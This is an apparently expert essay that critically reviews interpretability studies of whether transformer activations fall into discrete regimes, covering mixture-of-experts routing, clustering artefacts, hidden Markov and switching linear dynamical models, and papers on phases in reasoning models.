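We can't infer from the residual stream's additive design whether a model will respond to small steps in proportion, with plateaus, or with a sudden change. Researchers often describe the residual stream as linear, but Hewitt's *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that this is true only in a sense that is of little use to them. The layers' outputs do add up, but if an experimenter adds a vector $v$ after layer 6, layer 7 receives a different activation and outputs something different, and so do the layers after it. The change at layer 12 is therefore not simply $v$. Hewitt adds that even a network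 without residual connections is linear in the same sense, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer's output and 0 on all the others.

### Mixture-of-experts routing

Some transformers do have a hard switch by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many feed-forward networks, known as experts, and a small router scores them for each token. Liu (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering*, writes the layer's output as

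$$f(x) = \sum_{e=1}^{E} g_e(x)\, f_e(x)$$

where $f_e$ is an expert and $g_e$ the weight that the router gives it. Under fully soft routing, every expert can contribute and the weights shift gradually. Under top-$k$ routing, at most $k$ weights are above zero.

Top-$k$ routing can make a layer's output jump, which a ReLU cannot do. Suppose a layer uses eight experts at a time, and the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts have almost equal router scores. A tiny change in the activation can swap them, replacing one expert's contribution with the other's. If the eight weights are equal, an eighth of the total weight moves to a different expert at once.

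The number of settings is again enormous. A layer that picks 8 experts out of 256 can choose

$$\binom{256}{8} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{14}$$

different sets. That is for one token in one layer. Each layer has its own router, so two such layers allow about $1.7 \times 10^{29}$ combinations, and the routers choose again at the next token. "Loaves" and "morning" could use different experts even though both belong to the same stretch of prose.

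These choices would form a model-wide mode only if they were strongly correlated. A few combinations would have to account for most tokens, persist over stretches of text and change in many layers at about the same time. This is easier to check in a mixture-of-experts model, where the choices are explicit, than in a dense model, which runs the same feed-forward networks on every token and would have to learn any routing within them.

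The experts would also need to compute in different ways. Liu compared the average Jacobians of eight experts by cosine similarity, where 1 means two matrices are the same up to scale and 0 means they are unrelated. In a small network trained on random vectors, the similarities were typically between −0.01 and 0.015. In a three-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text, they averaged about −0.04 under top-$k$ routing. The experts evidently do not share one rule. But large random matrices are almost always nearly unrelated, so experts with independent random weights would probably score near zero before any training. The low similarity therefore doesn't show that the experts specialize in different kinds of text.

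### Stages across depth

A transformer's layers do different jobs, and researchers sometimes describe them in terms that sound like modes. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic, but otherwise the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Based on this and other measurements, they propose four stages, in which the earliest layers combine tokens into words and names, the next build features of the context, later ones turn those features into predictions, and the last sharpen the predictions by suppressing unlikely tokens.

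Every token passes through all of these stages in the same order, so they are not regimes in the hypothesis's sense. A regime would appear as a difference between contexts at the same depth, for example if layer 8 did one job on prose and another on arithmetic. The measurements average over a large sample of mixed text, so they would look much the same whether or not such differences existed. Lad and colleagues also call the boundaries between stages fuzzy and say that more than one stage can occur at once.

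In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) describe a more discrete pattern. They applied the unembedding to the activations at each layer of GPT-2 XL to see which tokens ranked highest there. The top-ranked token tended to settle first, the second-ranked token at a later layer, and so on. They interpret settling each token as a separate task, with a discrete switch from one task to the next. A simple classifier could identify the current task from an activation with 91.4% accuracy, against 20% by chance.

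They then repeated the test on a GPT-2 XL with random weights. The classifier was still right 86.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. An untrained model has not learned to reason, recall or refuse, so much of this pattern must come from the architecture. Rankings also change in discrete steps by definition, even when the scores behind them change smoothly. Whatever explains the order in which tokens settle, a model can go through the same sequence at every position, in prose or arithmetic. Studies that look for regimes therefore need to compare activations from the same layer, or they may mistake differences between layers for differences between modes.

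### What the weights decide

The same components can produce either gradual or abrupt changes between contexts. Suppose 1,000 neurons switch on or off along a straight path from a typical prose activation to a typical arithmetic one. If their thresholds are spread evenly, ten neurons switch in each hundredth of the path, and the model's rule changes gradually even if every neuron is a perfect switch. If 900 of the thresholds lie within one hundredth of the path, the rule changes almost at once, even if each neuron is slightly smooth.

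Training determines where the thresholds lie, so researchers can't tell from the architecture alone whether a transformer uses discrete modes. They have to measure how the switching points of neurons, heads and routers are distributed between contexts, and check whether these points cluster in the same places across many texts.

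## How are regimes searched for in a model's activations?

Researchers usually search for regimes in whole activation vectors rather than in individual neurons or heads. They run a model on many texts, save a vector for each token or sentence, and fit a statistical model that sorts these vectors into a few groups. The simplest method is a classifier, which tests whether activations reveal a mode that the researcher chose in advance. Clustering groups the vectors without predefined labels. A hidden Markov model (HMM) also accounts for the order in which the groups occur, and a switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) adds a rule for how activations change from one step to the next within each group. All four methods can produce apparent regimes from data that have none.

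### Classifying prompted modes

One approach is to ask a model to work in different ways and check whether its activations differ. *Measuring Latent Operator States in Transformer Mid-Layers*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, describes such an experiment with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The prompts asked the model to apply "operators", such as summarising, critiquing or reframing, to varied content. The experimenter recorded how the activations changed over 32 generated tokens and assigned each example to the operator with the nearest average. On 600 examples, this gave an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of about 0.61, compared with 0.33 by chance.

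But a summary and a critique are different texts, and the activations may only reflect that difference. As a control, the experimenter replaced the instruction with a constant placeholder. The signal disappeared at layer 0 but remained in the middle layers. This doesn't answer the objection, because with the instruction gone, only the words the model had written could still identify the operator. The loss at layer 0 suggests that single words don't identify it, but middle layers combine words into meanings, and critiques of any topic have something in common. For the same reason, the classifier's success on content it had not seen does little to answer the objection.

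A better control is a second classifier that reads only the generated text. If it does as well as the first, the activations have added nothing. If it does worse, it may just be a weak classifier, since a language model's activations are an unusually rich description of a text. A more informative test is to place the same sentence after different instructions and compare the activations on that sentence. Any difference must come from the instructions, but it might show only that the activations retain information about them.

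### Why clustering always returns clusters

The most common clustering method is k-means. It places $K$ centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The analyst has to choose $K$ beforehand, as *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) points out, and the algorithm returns $K$ groups whatever the data look like.

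The groups can also look impressive when they mean nothing. A uniform variable between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12. If we cut it in the middle, each half has variance 1/48, so knowing which half a value is in "explains" three quarters of the variance. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the halves on either side of the median have means of about −0.80 and 0.80, and the label explains the square of that:

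$$1 - \frac{1/48}{1/12} = 75\%, \qquad \left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\right)^2 = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 64\%$$

Neither the Gaussian nor the uniform variable has groups, and the Gaussian is densest where we cut it. Finer cuts explain even more variance, with four equal slices of the uniform variable explaining 94%.

An ordinary significance test can't show that two clusters are distinct regimes, because clustering itself creates a difference between them. If we split a thousand Gaussian values at their median, for example, the test will find a large difference between the halves. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) corrects for this by calculating how likely a difference that large would be by chance, given that k-means produced those clusters. The correction helps keep analysts from mistaking noise for a real difference, but a continuous gradient cut in two can still pass the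 test, because its ends do have different averages.

Other checks are more useful. Researchers can project fresh data onto the line between two cluster centres and see whether the density dips in the middle. A scatter plot coloured by cluster is no substitute, because k-means always draws clean borders, even through a single cloud. Researchers can also repeat the clustering on new samples, since arbitrary boundaries often move. But a long, thin cloud will split across its long axis nearly every time, so stable clusters need not have a gap between them. The most demanding check is to generate artificial data with the same averages, correlations and drift over time as the real data but no groups, and run the same analysis on both. Only structure that this continuous baseline does not reproduce is evidence of regimes.

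Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, clustered the steps that three small models wrote out before answering a question. They found five clusters, having set $K$ to 5, and gave them names such as "problem framing" and "answer synthesis". In a two-dimensional map the clusters barely overlapped. But their measurements may have produced much of this order. They described step $t$ by the 64 largest eigenvalues of a matrix that accumulates over the response:

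$$G_t = G_{t-1} + X_t^{\top} X_t$$

where $X_t$ contains the token vectors of step $t$. Adding $X_t^{\top}X_t$ can raise the eigenvalues but never lower them, so all 64 numbers can only grow as the response gets longer. K-means would then tend to divide responses into early, middle and late steps, whatever the model was doing. Yu and colleagues count it in favour of their labels that the clusters sit at different average positions, but the growing matrix alone would have the same effect. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) has since adopted the same cumulative method and treats each cluster as a distinct conceptual function.

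*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on the clustering algorithm. The researchers took sentences that gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, wrote while reasoning about moves in a small grid world, and averaged the layer-15 activations over each sentence. K-means assigned every sentence to one of 12 clusters. HDBSCAN, which forms clusters only where points are dense, left out 77.1% of the sentences as noise. It should have clustered more of them if the regimes were well separated, but density is hard to estimate in the 100 dimensions they used, so the result doesn't prove that the states form a continuum.

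The k-means clusters also agreed poorly (0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1) with separate labels for what each sentence was doing, such as reading the grid or solving the problem, and the researchers gave the clusters numbers instead of names. The clusters were still informative. One contained 14.0% of the sentences at which the model settled on its final move, but only 5.9% of control sentences from similar positions. However, dividing a continuum at an arbitrary point can also produce informative groups. For example, knowing whether someone is "tall" or "short" helps predict their weight.

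### Adding the order of events

Yu and colleagues also counted how often each cluster followed each other cluster, which treats the cluster labels as the model's states. A hidden Markov model (HMM) instead treats the labels as noisy evidence of a hidden state. The process moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities, and each state produces each label with its own probability. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026), a tutorial on the actions of people taking tests, describes the standard procedure. The analyst fits HMMs with different numbers of states, picks one using a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity, and then computes the most probable sequence of states.

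An HMM can ignore a stray label in the middle of a long run, and it estimates how long each state persists. But smooth drift also produces persistence. Suppose a Gaussian quantity drifts with a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next, and we label each step by whether the quantity is positive or negative. The label stays the same with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.9)}{\pi} \approx 0.86$$

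so an average run lasts about seven steps. An HMM fitted to these labels could report two persistent states, although the quantity spends much of its time near zero. The clustering step has already thrown away the values that would show this.

### Switching linear dynamical systems

An SLDS keeps the vectors and asks whether they move by different rules at different times. It has a hidden regime $z_t$ and a vector $x_t$:

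$$P(z_{t+1} = j \mid z_t = i) = T_{ij}$$

$$x_{t+1} = A_{z_{t+1}} x_t + b_{z_{t+1}} + \varepsilon_{t+1}, \qquad \varepsilon_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, Q_{z_{t+1}})$$

The transition matrix $T$ gives the probability of moving from one regime to another. Each regime has its own linear rule, with a matrix $A$ and an offset $b$, and its own amount of noise $Q$. The general model assumes that researchers see $x_t$ only through noisy measurements, but they can read a language model's activations directly.

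Neuroscientists use these models to divide recordings of brain activity into segments, though the method predates this use. *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) traces it to work from 1970.

As a small example, suppose a single number $x$ follows one of two regimes at each step, $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + 1$ or $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t - 1$, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first rule pulls $x$ towards 10 and the second towards −10. If $x$ moves from 5 to 5.3, the first rule predicts 5.5 and the second predicts 3.5, so the move is about 600 times as likely under the first.

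In practice, neither the rules nor the regimes are known at the start, so the fitting algorithm alternates between them. It begins with a rough guess, often from k-means. Using the current rules, it calculates $\gamma_t(j)$, the probability that the system was in regime $j$ at time $t$, by passing forwards and backwards through the sequence so that neighbouring steps also count as evidence. It then refits each rule by a regression in which every step counts in proportion to that probability:

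$$(\hat{A}_j, \hat{b}_j) = \arg\min_{A,\,b} \sum_t \gamma_{t+1}(j)\, \lVert x_{t+1} - A x_t - b \rVert^2$$

The remaining errors give a new estimate of $Q_j$, and the expected number of switches gives a new $T$. The algorithm repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. It can converge to a mediocre solution, so the result depends on the starting guess.

To choose the number of regimes, researchers usually fit several models and take the one with the lowest BIC (Bayesian information criterion):

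$$\text{BIC} = -2 \ln L + p \ln n$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the data, $p$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of observations. With 40-dimensional vectors and unrestricted noise, each extra regime adds about 2,460 parameters. With 40,000 steps, it has to improve the log-likelihood by about 13,000, or a third of a nat per step, to pay for itself.

That is a real hurdle, but BIC only ranks the candidates and doesn't test whether any of them is true. Suppose the true rule is the smooth curve $x_{t+1} = x_t^2$, with $x_t$ uniform between −1 and 1. One straight line explains none of the variance in the next value. Two lines, one on each side of zero, explain 94%, and four explain 99.6%. A switching model would easily beat a single linear rule, although the slope changes gradually and there are no regimes. With more data, BIC would tend to favour more pieces.

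The standard SLDS also doesn't fit well with what a regime has to be in a transformer, because its chance of switching depends on the current regime but not on the position of $x_t$, as if the mode were stored separately. Linderman and colleagues demonstrated the problem with artificial data that circle an oval track under four rules. The standard model switched at the wrong places, and its simulated paths looked nothing like laps. Their recurrent SLDS reproduced the laps. Its switching probabilities depend on $x_t$, which also makes it the more natural choice for a transformer.

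Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, don't fix the number of regimes. They studied recurrent networks, which update a single state vector at each step. They use the network's own Jacobian at a nearby reference point instead of a list of fitted rules, and a second network learns to choose that point. The reference points can be few and separate or form a continuum. A network trained to remember three binary inputs ended up with eight reference points, equal to the number of possible input combinations. They also applied the method to recordings from a monkey's motor system. The method would be a fairer test of discrete regimes than a model with $K$ set in advance, but it has to train together with the network under study, and a transformer has no single state vector that determines the next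 one.

### Four regimes in written reasoning

*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, by Carson and Reisizadeh, applies an SLDS to language models. The researchers had eight models, from Gemma-2B to Llama-2-70B, write out their reasoning on questions from standard benchmarks (seven according to the abstract, eight listed in the text). They saved the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence and discarded small moves from one sentence's activation to the next. This left 40,000 moves across about 9,800 chains of reasoning. To make the fitting practical, they projected the activations onto 40 dimensions, which hold about half the variance.

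A single linear rule predicted the next sentence's activation with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of about 0.51. Its errors bunched around several sizes, and neither a Gaussian nor a Laplace distribution fitted them. The researchers then fitted mixtures of Gaussians to the projected errors. BIC and a similar criterion suggested four components, which became the four regimes of the SLDS. The researchers interpret these regimes as phases such as systematic decomposition, answer synthesis, exploration and failure loops.

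To see which parts of the model mattered, they removed them one at a time:

| Model | $R^2$ on held-out data |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 dimensions | 0.74 |
| One regime, 40 dimensions | 0.58 |
| Four regimes, no projection | 0.60 |
| Four regimes, each with only a constant offset | 0.35 |
| Single linear rule | 0.51 |

The fair comparison for switching is between the first two rows, which show a gain of 0.16. The main text gives 0.68 for the full model and doesn't explain the difference from 0.74. It is also unclear which activations were used to infer the regime. The paper defines the regime probabilities using only activations up to the current sentence, but says they come from forward-backward inference, which also uses later ones. If the next activation helped select the rule for predicting it, the four-regime model had an advantage that a one-regime model cannot have.

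The fitted rules carried over better between tasks than between models. A model fitted to Llama-2-70B on maths problems reached 0.73 on the same problems, 0.65 when Llama answered general-knowledge questions, and 0.48 when Mistral-7B answered the maths problems.

### From errors to "reasoning regimes"

The weakest part of this argument is the inference from several peaks in the errors to several ways of reasoning. Longer sentences probably move the activation further, and a sentence that ends in a question mark may produce a different final activation from one that ends in a full stop. If the histogram combines several models whose activations differ in scale, each model could add its own peak. Discarding the small moves also makes the remaining ones look more abrupt. None of these effects involves a change in how the model reasons.

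The failure of the Gaussian and Laplace distributions to fit the errors is even weaker evidence. If the amount of noise varies continuously from sentence to sentence, the errors will have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a mixture of Gaussians will need several components to match them. The count of four regimes therefore depends partly on the use of a Gaussian mixture. Carson and Reisizadeh describe the true pattern of peaks as complex and the four-regime model as a parsimonious approximation. Each chain also has only about four moves, so it is hard to see whether a regime persists.

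Their second experiment is more persuasive. They inserted misinformation into about 3,000 longer chains of reasoning by Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B, each around 50 steps, and repeatedly measured a "belief score", the model's probability for "true" divided by its combined probability for "true" and "false". The scores tended to stay near 0 or jump to near 1. An SLDS with three regimes predicted the next activation with an $R^2$ of 0.72 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma, compared with 0.48 and 0.46 for a GRU, a recurrent network that can learn smooth nonlinear rules. The first experiment needed a baseline like this. The GRU figures here come from the paper's results table, but its text gives 0.57 to 0.58.

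The jump in belief is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score converts a difference between two logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) into a number between 0 and 1. If that difference followed a single Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5, about 78% of the belief scores would still fall below 0.2 or above 0.8. The misleading prompts also arrived suddenly at predetermined steps, so a sudden response is unsurprising. A histogram of the logit difference itself, with the misinformation strengthened gradually, would have been more informative.

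Another control is to shuffle the order of the sentences. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* that shuffling removed their switching model's advantage over a linear one. Shuffling would also disrupt a smoothly changing process, so this result does not establish that the regimes are discrete.

### Hundreds of groups in a small model

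In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) clustered tokens by their susceptibility vectors instead of their activations, without choosing the number of clusters in advance. They studied Pythia-14M, a small language model with 14 million parameters. To compute the vector for a token in its context, they varied the model's weights slightly around their trained values and measured how changes in each attention head went together with changes in the model's error on that token. This gives one number per head. Two tokens have similar vectors if the model relies on its heads in similar ways to predict them, so the method comes closer to measuring computation than a map of activations does.

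They computed these vectors for 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text, including code, legal documents and scientific papers, and linked each token to its nearest neighbours. Then they searched for groups with low conductance, where conductance is the share of a group's links that lead outside it. It is near 0 for a well-separated group and about 1 for a random set of tokens.

The search found 510 groups, many of which reflected a token's role rather than its spelling. Asterisks used for multiplication were in different groups from asterisks used for formatting, while "will", "must" and "should" shared a group when they followed a subject. About half of the groups matched a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in a larger Pythia model. The groups remained much better connected than random sets when the researchers recalculated the vectors with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

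The exact number of groups matters little because it depends on the conductance threshold and the number of neighbours, and it fell to between 241 and 358 in new searches of larger models. Gordon and colleagues suspect that this drop is partly due to noisier measurements. But all these counts are far above four, and the groups are narrow. One of the larger groups, for prepositions, contains 7,071 tokens, less than 1% of the total.

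These groups are not regimes in the strict sense, because they don't last. A single HTML tag passes through separate groups for the opening bracket, the tag name, the attributes and the closing bracket. This resembles the picture in which many features switch on and off without any global mode. But the method looks for small groups at the edges of the data. It often encountered a large central mass first and set aside pieces of it that had too many outside links. A few broad regimes could still exist as collections of these small groups, for instance if all the groups for code depended on a common set of heads. To test that, researchers would have to cluster the groups and check whether a long stretch of text stays within one collection.

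## Do reasoning models pass through distinct phases?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. These steps often seem to fall into phases, such as setting up the problem, calculating, checking the work and giving the answer. Two studies from 2026 looked for phases in the activations and reached opposite conclusions. Both used switching models and included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on reasoning generated by the larger DeepSeek-R1.

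### A search for labelled phases

In *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, Gupta and Kumar fitted an SLDS to the residual stream at layer 16, using 997 chains of reasoning about problems from the MATH benchmark. They compared the fitted states with labels for the phases of reasoning using normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the states and phases are independent and 1 if they match exactly. It did not exceed 0.005 in any setting they tried. The states were instead related to position in the chain and token type. Gupta and Kumar conclude that reasoning is continuous and that methods built on discrete phases will describe it poorly.

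The mismatch is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the computation is continuous. Phase labels divide a chain by the apparent purpose of the text, and a model could have sharp regimes that don't match those labels. For example, copying a number from the question and computing a new one might be two different regimes, and both happen during setup, calculation and checking. The abstract also doesn't report a continuous model that fits the activations better than the SLDS.

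Gupta and Kumar's explanation for the failure further weakens the conclusion. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses activations by keeping the directions in which they vary most. Gupta and Kumar found almost no correlation (−0.025) between those directions and the ones that distinguish the phases, and they infer that PCA discards the phase signal. If so, an SLDS fitted after PCA would miss the phases even if they were discrete.

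They did find a small shift in activations at phase boundaries, of 0.293 standard deviations along the second principal component. Two bell curves that far apart overlap by 88%, so that component alone is almost useless for locating a boundary. But a hundred independent directions with shifts of that size would together tell two equally large groups apart with about 93% accuracy, so a weak shift along one direction is compatible with a clear shift in the whole space.

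It is also hard to tell how closely the states follow position. The evidence is a $\chi^2$ statistic of 2,343, which grows with the number of observations, $n$, as well as with the strength of the relation, and the abstract doesn't give $n$. For weakly related labels, the mutual information is roughly $\chi^2/2n$ nats. If $n$ were 100,000 tokens, that would be 0.012 nats, less than 1% of what it takes to identify one of four equally common states, but if $n$ were 5,000 sentences, it would be 0.23 nats, a substantial link.

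### Regimes from sentence to sentence

Harrasse and colleagues compared four reasoning models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the base models they came from. They used four benchmarks, mostly in maths, with 500 to 7,473 problems each. They recorded the activation at the last token of each sentence and compressed these activations with CEBRA, an encoder that neuroscientists developed for brain recordings. Then they fitted a switching model to the compressed vectors and used BIC to choose the number of regimes.

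Three of their measures matter most here. The effective number of regimes is the exponential of the entropy of regime use, so it equals $K$ when the model uses $K$ regimes equally. Persistence is the share of steps at which the regime stays the same. Transition structure is the total variation distance (TVD) between the distribution of the next regime and a uniform distribution over all regimes. Each cell gives the base model's value first and the reasoning model's second, averaged over the four benchmarks. I calculated the last column.

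| Model pair | Effective regimes $K$ | Persistence $p$ | TVD | $p - 1/K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

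Despite its title, *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* reports little change in persistence in two of the four model pairs, and a decrease in four of the 16 combinations of model pair and benchmark. On MATH-500, for example, persistence falls from 0.88 to 0.75 for the 1.5-billion-parameter pair. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge this variation and treat the rise in TVD, which occurs in every pair, as their most consistent evidence that fine-tuning gives the transitions more structure.

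But the last column reproduces the TVD figures to within 0.02. If staying in the same regime is the only transition more likely than $1/K$, the TVD is exactly $p - 1/K$, however the model distributes its remaining transitions. The rise in TVD therefore contains almost no information about which regime tends to follow which. It reflects higher persistence in the Llama pair and the larger number of regimes in the 14-billion-parameter pair.

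Both of those changes could come from the length of the chains, since reasoning models tend to write much more before answering. Suppose an activation drifts smoothly over a chain and a switching model cuts the drift into five equal stretches. Each segment would be three sentences long in a 15-sentence chain and nine in a 45-sentence chain. More sentences also make it easier for extra regimes to overcome the BIC penalty. When Harrasse and colleagues restricted the comparison to GSM8K problems that both models solved, using five regimes for each, the average segment grew from 2.86 sentences to 8.65 in the 14-billion-parameter pair. That rules out the reasoning model's higher accuracy as the explanation, but not its longer chains. Cutting both models' chains to the same number of sentences would help control for length, as would measuring segments as a fraction of the chain.

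The table's figures for the three smaller pairs come from the final layers, although the appendix recommends middle layers because final-layer activations tend to collapse into a few modes of token prediction. Those modes could therefore account for some of the regimes. The choice of layer doesn't create the difference between base and reasoning models, however, because averages that include the middle layers show a similar contrast.

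Harrasse and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 reasoning chains and checked it at intervals. In the first quarter of training, the effective number of regimes rose from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 2 to 9 on MATH-500. Persistence fell over the run, though they suggest longer or fuller training might reverse this. The number of regimes looks to me more like a property of the fit than a count of modes, because it grew so much more on one benchmark than on the other.

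### What the encoder adds

PCA has no notion of time. CEBRA learns a compressed representation by comparing pairs of sentences. It pulls the vectors of neighbouring sentences together and pushes apart those of sentences that are far apart or come from different problems. For a sentence $t$, the training loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{z_t \cdot z_{t^+}/\tau}}{e^{z_t \cdot z_{t^+}/\tau} + \sum_{t^-} e^{z_t \cdot z_{t^-}/\tau}}$$

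where $z_{t^+}$ is the vector of a neighbour, the vectors $z_{t^-}$ are the ones to push away, and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes them. This objective rewards slow change, and slow change produces persistent regimes.

To check for this, Harrasse and colleagues retrained the encoder on pairs of non-adjacent sentences from the same chain. Persistence in the 14-billion-parameter base model fell from 0.74 to 0.50 on GSM8K, so the original encoder had evidently created much of the persistence measured there. In the reasoning model it fell only from 0.82 to 0.76. Persistence was still higher in the reasoning model than in the base model in all 12 combinations they tested. This is their best control, but it doesn't remove every artificial source of persistence. An encoder trained to place any two sentences of a chain close together can learn features that persist through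 the whole chain, such as the topic of the problem.

When Harrasse and colleagues used PCA instead of CEBRA, the switching model predicted about as well in some settings but produced more regimes, and they were shorter. The contrast between base and reasoning models remained. They preferred CEBRA because it better balanced prediction and structure, where structure includes having a small number of persistent regimes. That is a reasonable way to get a readable description, but because they chose CEBRA partly for producing such regimes, finding them is weak evidence that the language model has them.

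They also give a mathematical criterion for when CEBRA should beat PCA. It compares how well each encoder separates the regimes with how much a wrong regime would hurt prediction. The derivation gives only an upper limit on each encoder's prediction error, so the encoder with the smaller limit may not have the smaller error. The criterion held in 16 of 24 cases for reasoning models and 4 of 16 for base models, though a remark elsewhere in the appendix states that it held in every case.

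The switching model predicts the encoder's output rather than the original activations. An encoder that kept only position in the chain would therefore make the next vector very easy to predict, while discarding everything about how the language model computes. In practice, the compressed vectors are far from fully predictable. The switching model explained 24% of the variance on GSM8K for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at layer 22, compared with 45% for that model's base model.

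### What depends on the order of sentences

In the 12 runs that Harrasse and colleagues report for GSM8K and MATH-500, switching between regimes raised $R^2$ by 0.035 to 0.116 over a single linear rule. The gain was larger in the base model in all six pairings, whereas we would expect a larger gain in the fine-tuned model if fine-tuning created more distinct regimes. The regime labels also come from the whole chain, including the sentence being predicted, so part of the gain may come from information that a real prediction would not have. The same doubt applies to *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*.

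Shuffling the sentences made the gain negative everywhere, as low as −0.437. A switching model can always match a single linear rule by using that rule in every regime, so a result that bad means the fit went wrong on the shuffled data.

If a chain uses five regimes equally and in random order, its average segment is 1.25 sentences long. In the Llama base model, shuffling shortened the average segment on MATH-500 only from 3.91 sentences to 3.71, so either one regime covered most sentences or whole chains stayed in a single regime. In both cases, most of the measured persistence in that model does not come from moving through phases. Order contributed much more in the corresponding reasoning model, where shuffling shortened the average segment from 6.79 sentences to 2.14.

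Harrasse and colleagues then asked whether the regimes behave as a first-order Markov chain, in which the next regime depends only on the current one. Yu and colleagues had assumed this for their clusters of reasoning steps. One check compares the observed two-step transitions $T^{(2)}$ with the square of the one-step matrix:

$$T^{(2)} \approx T^2$$

Sequences from reasoning models came closer to satisfying this than scrambled sequences did. They usually also passed a second check, in which a chain with a one-step memory had a better BIC score than one with a two-step memory.

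A continuous process with no discrete states can also come close to behaving like a Markov chain. If we label the drifting Gaussian quantity from the previous section by its sign, the label stays the same over one step with probability 0.856. A Markov chain with that one-step probability would have the same label two steps later with probability 0.754, but the actual probability is 0.80. By the measure that Harrasse and colleagues use, the mismatch is only about 8%.

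Another check is whether the regimes carry over between tasks. With one encoder for all benchmarks and four regimes for each, the transition matrices for GSM8K, SVAMP (a set of arithmetic word problems) and MMLU-Pro (a broad knowledge test) had similarities of at least 0.85. But two matrices that each give every regime an 80% chance of continuing would score at least 0.80 even if their other transitions were completely different. The positions of the regimes also matched fairly well, at 0.76 or more, which is better evidence of shared structure.

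### Regimes and the stages of a solution

The match between regimes and stages is the result most at odds with Gupta and Kumar. Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence with a stage, such as planning, fact retrieval or self-checking. In the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, one regime contained 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. Another regime consisted mostly of sentences that gave the final answer. Planning and problem setup were spread over several regimes.

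The model uses about five regimes fairly evenly, so roughly a fifth of any stage would fall in each by chance, and this concentration is probably not due to chance. It may still come from the wording, since a sentence beginning "Wait, let me check" looks nothing like a line of algebra. Running a classifier on a different language model's activations for the same text would show how much of the match between regimes and stages is specific to the model that wrote it.

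### Swapping labels and steering the model

Harrasse and colleagues describe two experiments as causal. In one, the "state-swap ablation," they fit the switching model, shuffle which linear rule goes with which regime, and measure the effect on the model's predictions. The predictions became much worse, especially in later layers, and the researchers conclude that the regimes are distinct modes. But the shuffling changes only the statistical model, not the transformer, which has already produced its activations.

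A large drop doesn't require regimes either. The smooth curve $x_{t+1} = x_t^2$ from the previous section has none, and its two-line fit is

$$x_{t+1} \approx |x_t| - \tfrac{1}{6}$$

The line to the left of zero has slope −1, and the line to the right has slope 1. Swapping them lowers $R^2$ from 0.94 to about −14. The fit gets so much worse because the local slopes differ, as they do for any sufficiently curved function.

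In the transplant experiment, Harrasse and colleagues intervened on a transformer, the base model. Every 20 tokens, they read its activation, found the nearest regime in the reasoning model's switching model, looked up the most likely next regime, and pushed the activation in the direction that favours that regime. They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, it solved between 22% and 60% of them in at least one of eight new attempts, depending on the model and the benchmark.

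Harrasse and colleagues compare these figures with a baseline of zero, which is true only of the original eight attempts. A problem that the model solves 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts, and then a 57% chance of at least one success in the next eight. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the model would solve 47% of the selected problems in eight new attempts without steering. Hard problems probably have lower success rates than an even spread implies, so 47% is likely too high. The right baseline is a new set of eight unsteered attempts, which they don't report.

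Even a real improvement wouldn't show that the model moved between regimes. In these reasoning models, a regime continues from one sentence to the next about 80% of the time, so the "most likely next regime" is usually the current one, and most of the pushes would have steered the model toward staying in it. The push also has a fixed length of 8, unless the activation itself is shorter than 10, so its strength doesn't depend on how close a transition is.

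The location of the intervention also matters. The researchers intervened at layer 27 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and layer 31 of Llama, which they list as the final layers. A change there goes almost straight to the unembedding and alters the choice of the next token. It can affect later tokens mainly through the text already generated. Occasionally raising the probability of words such as "so" or "wait" might therefore work equally well.

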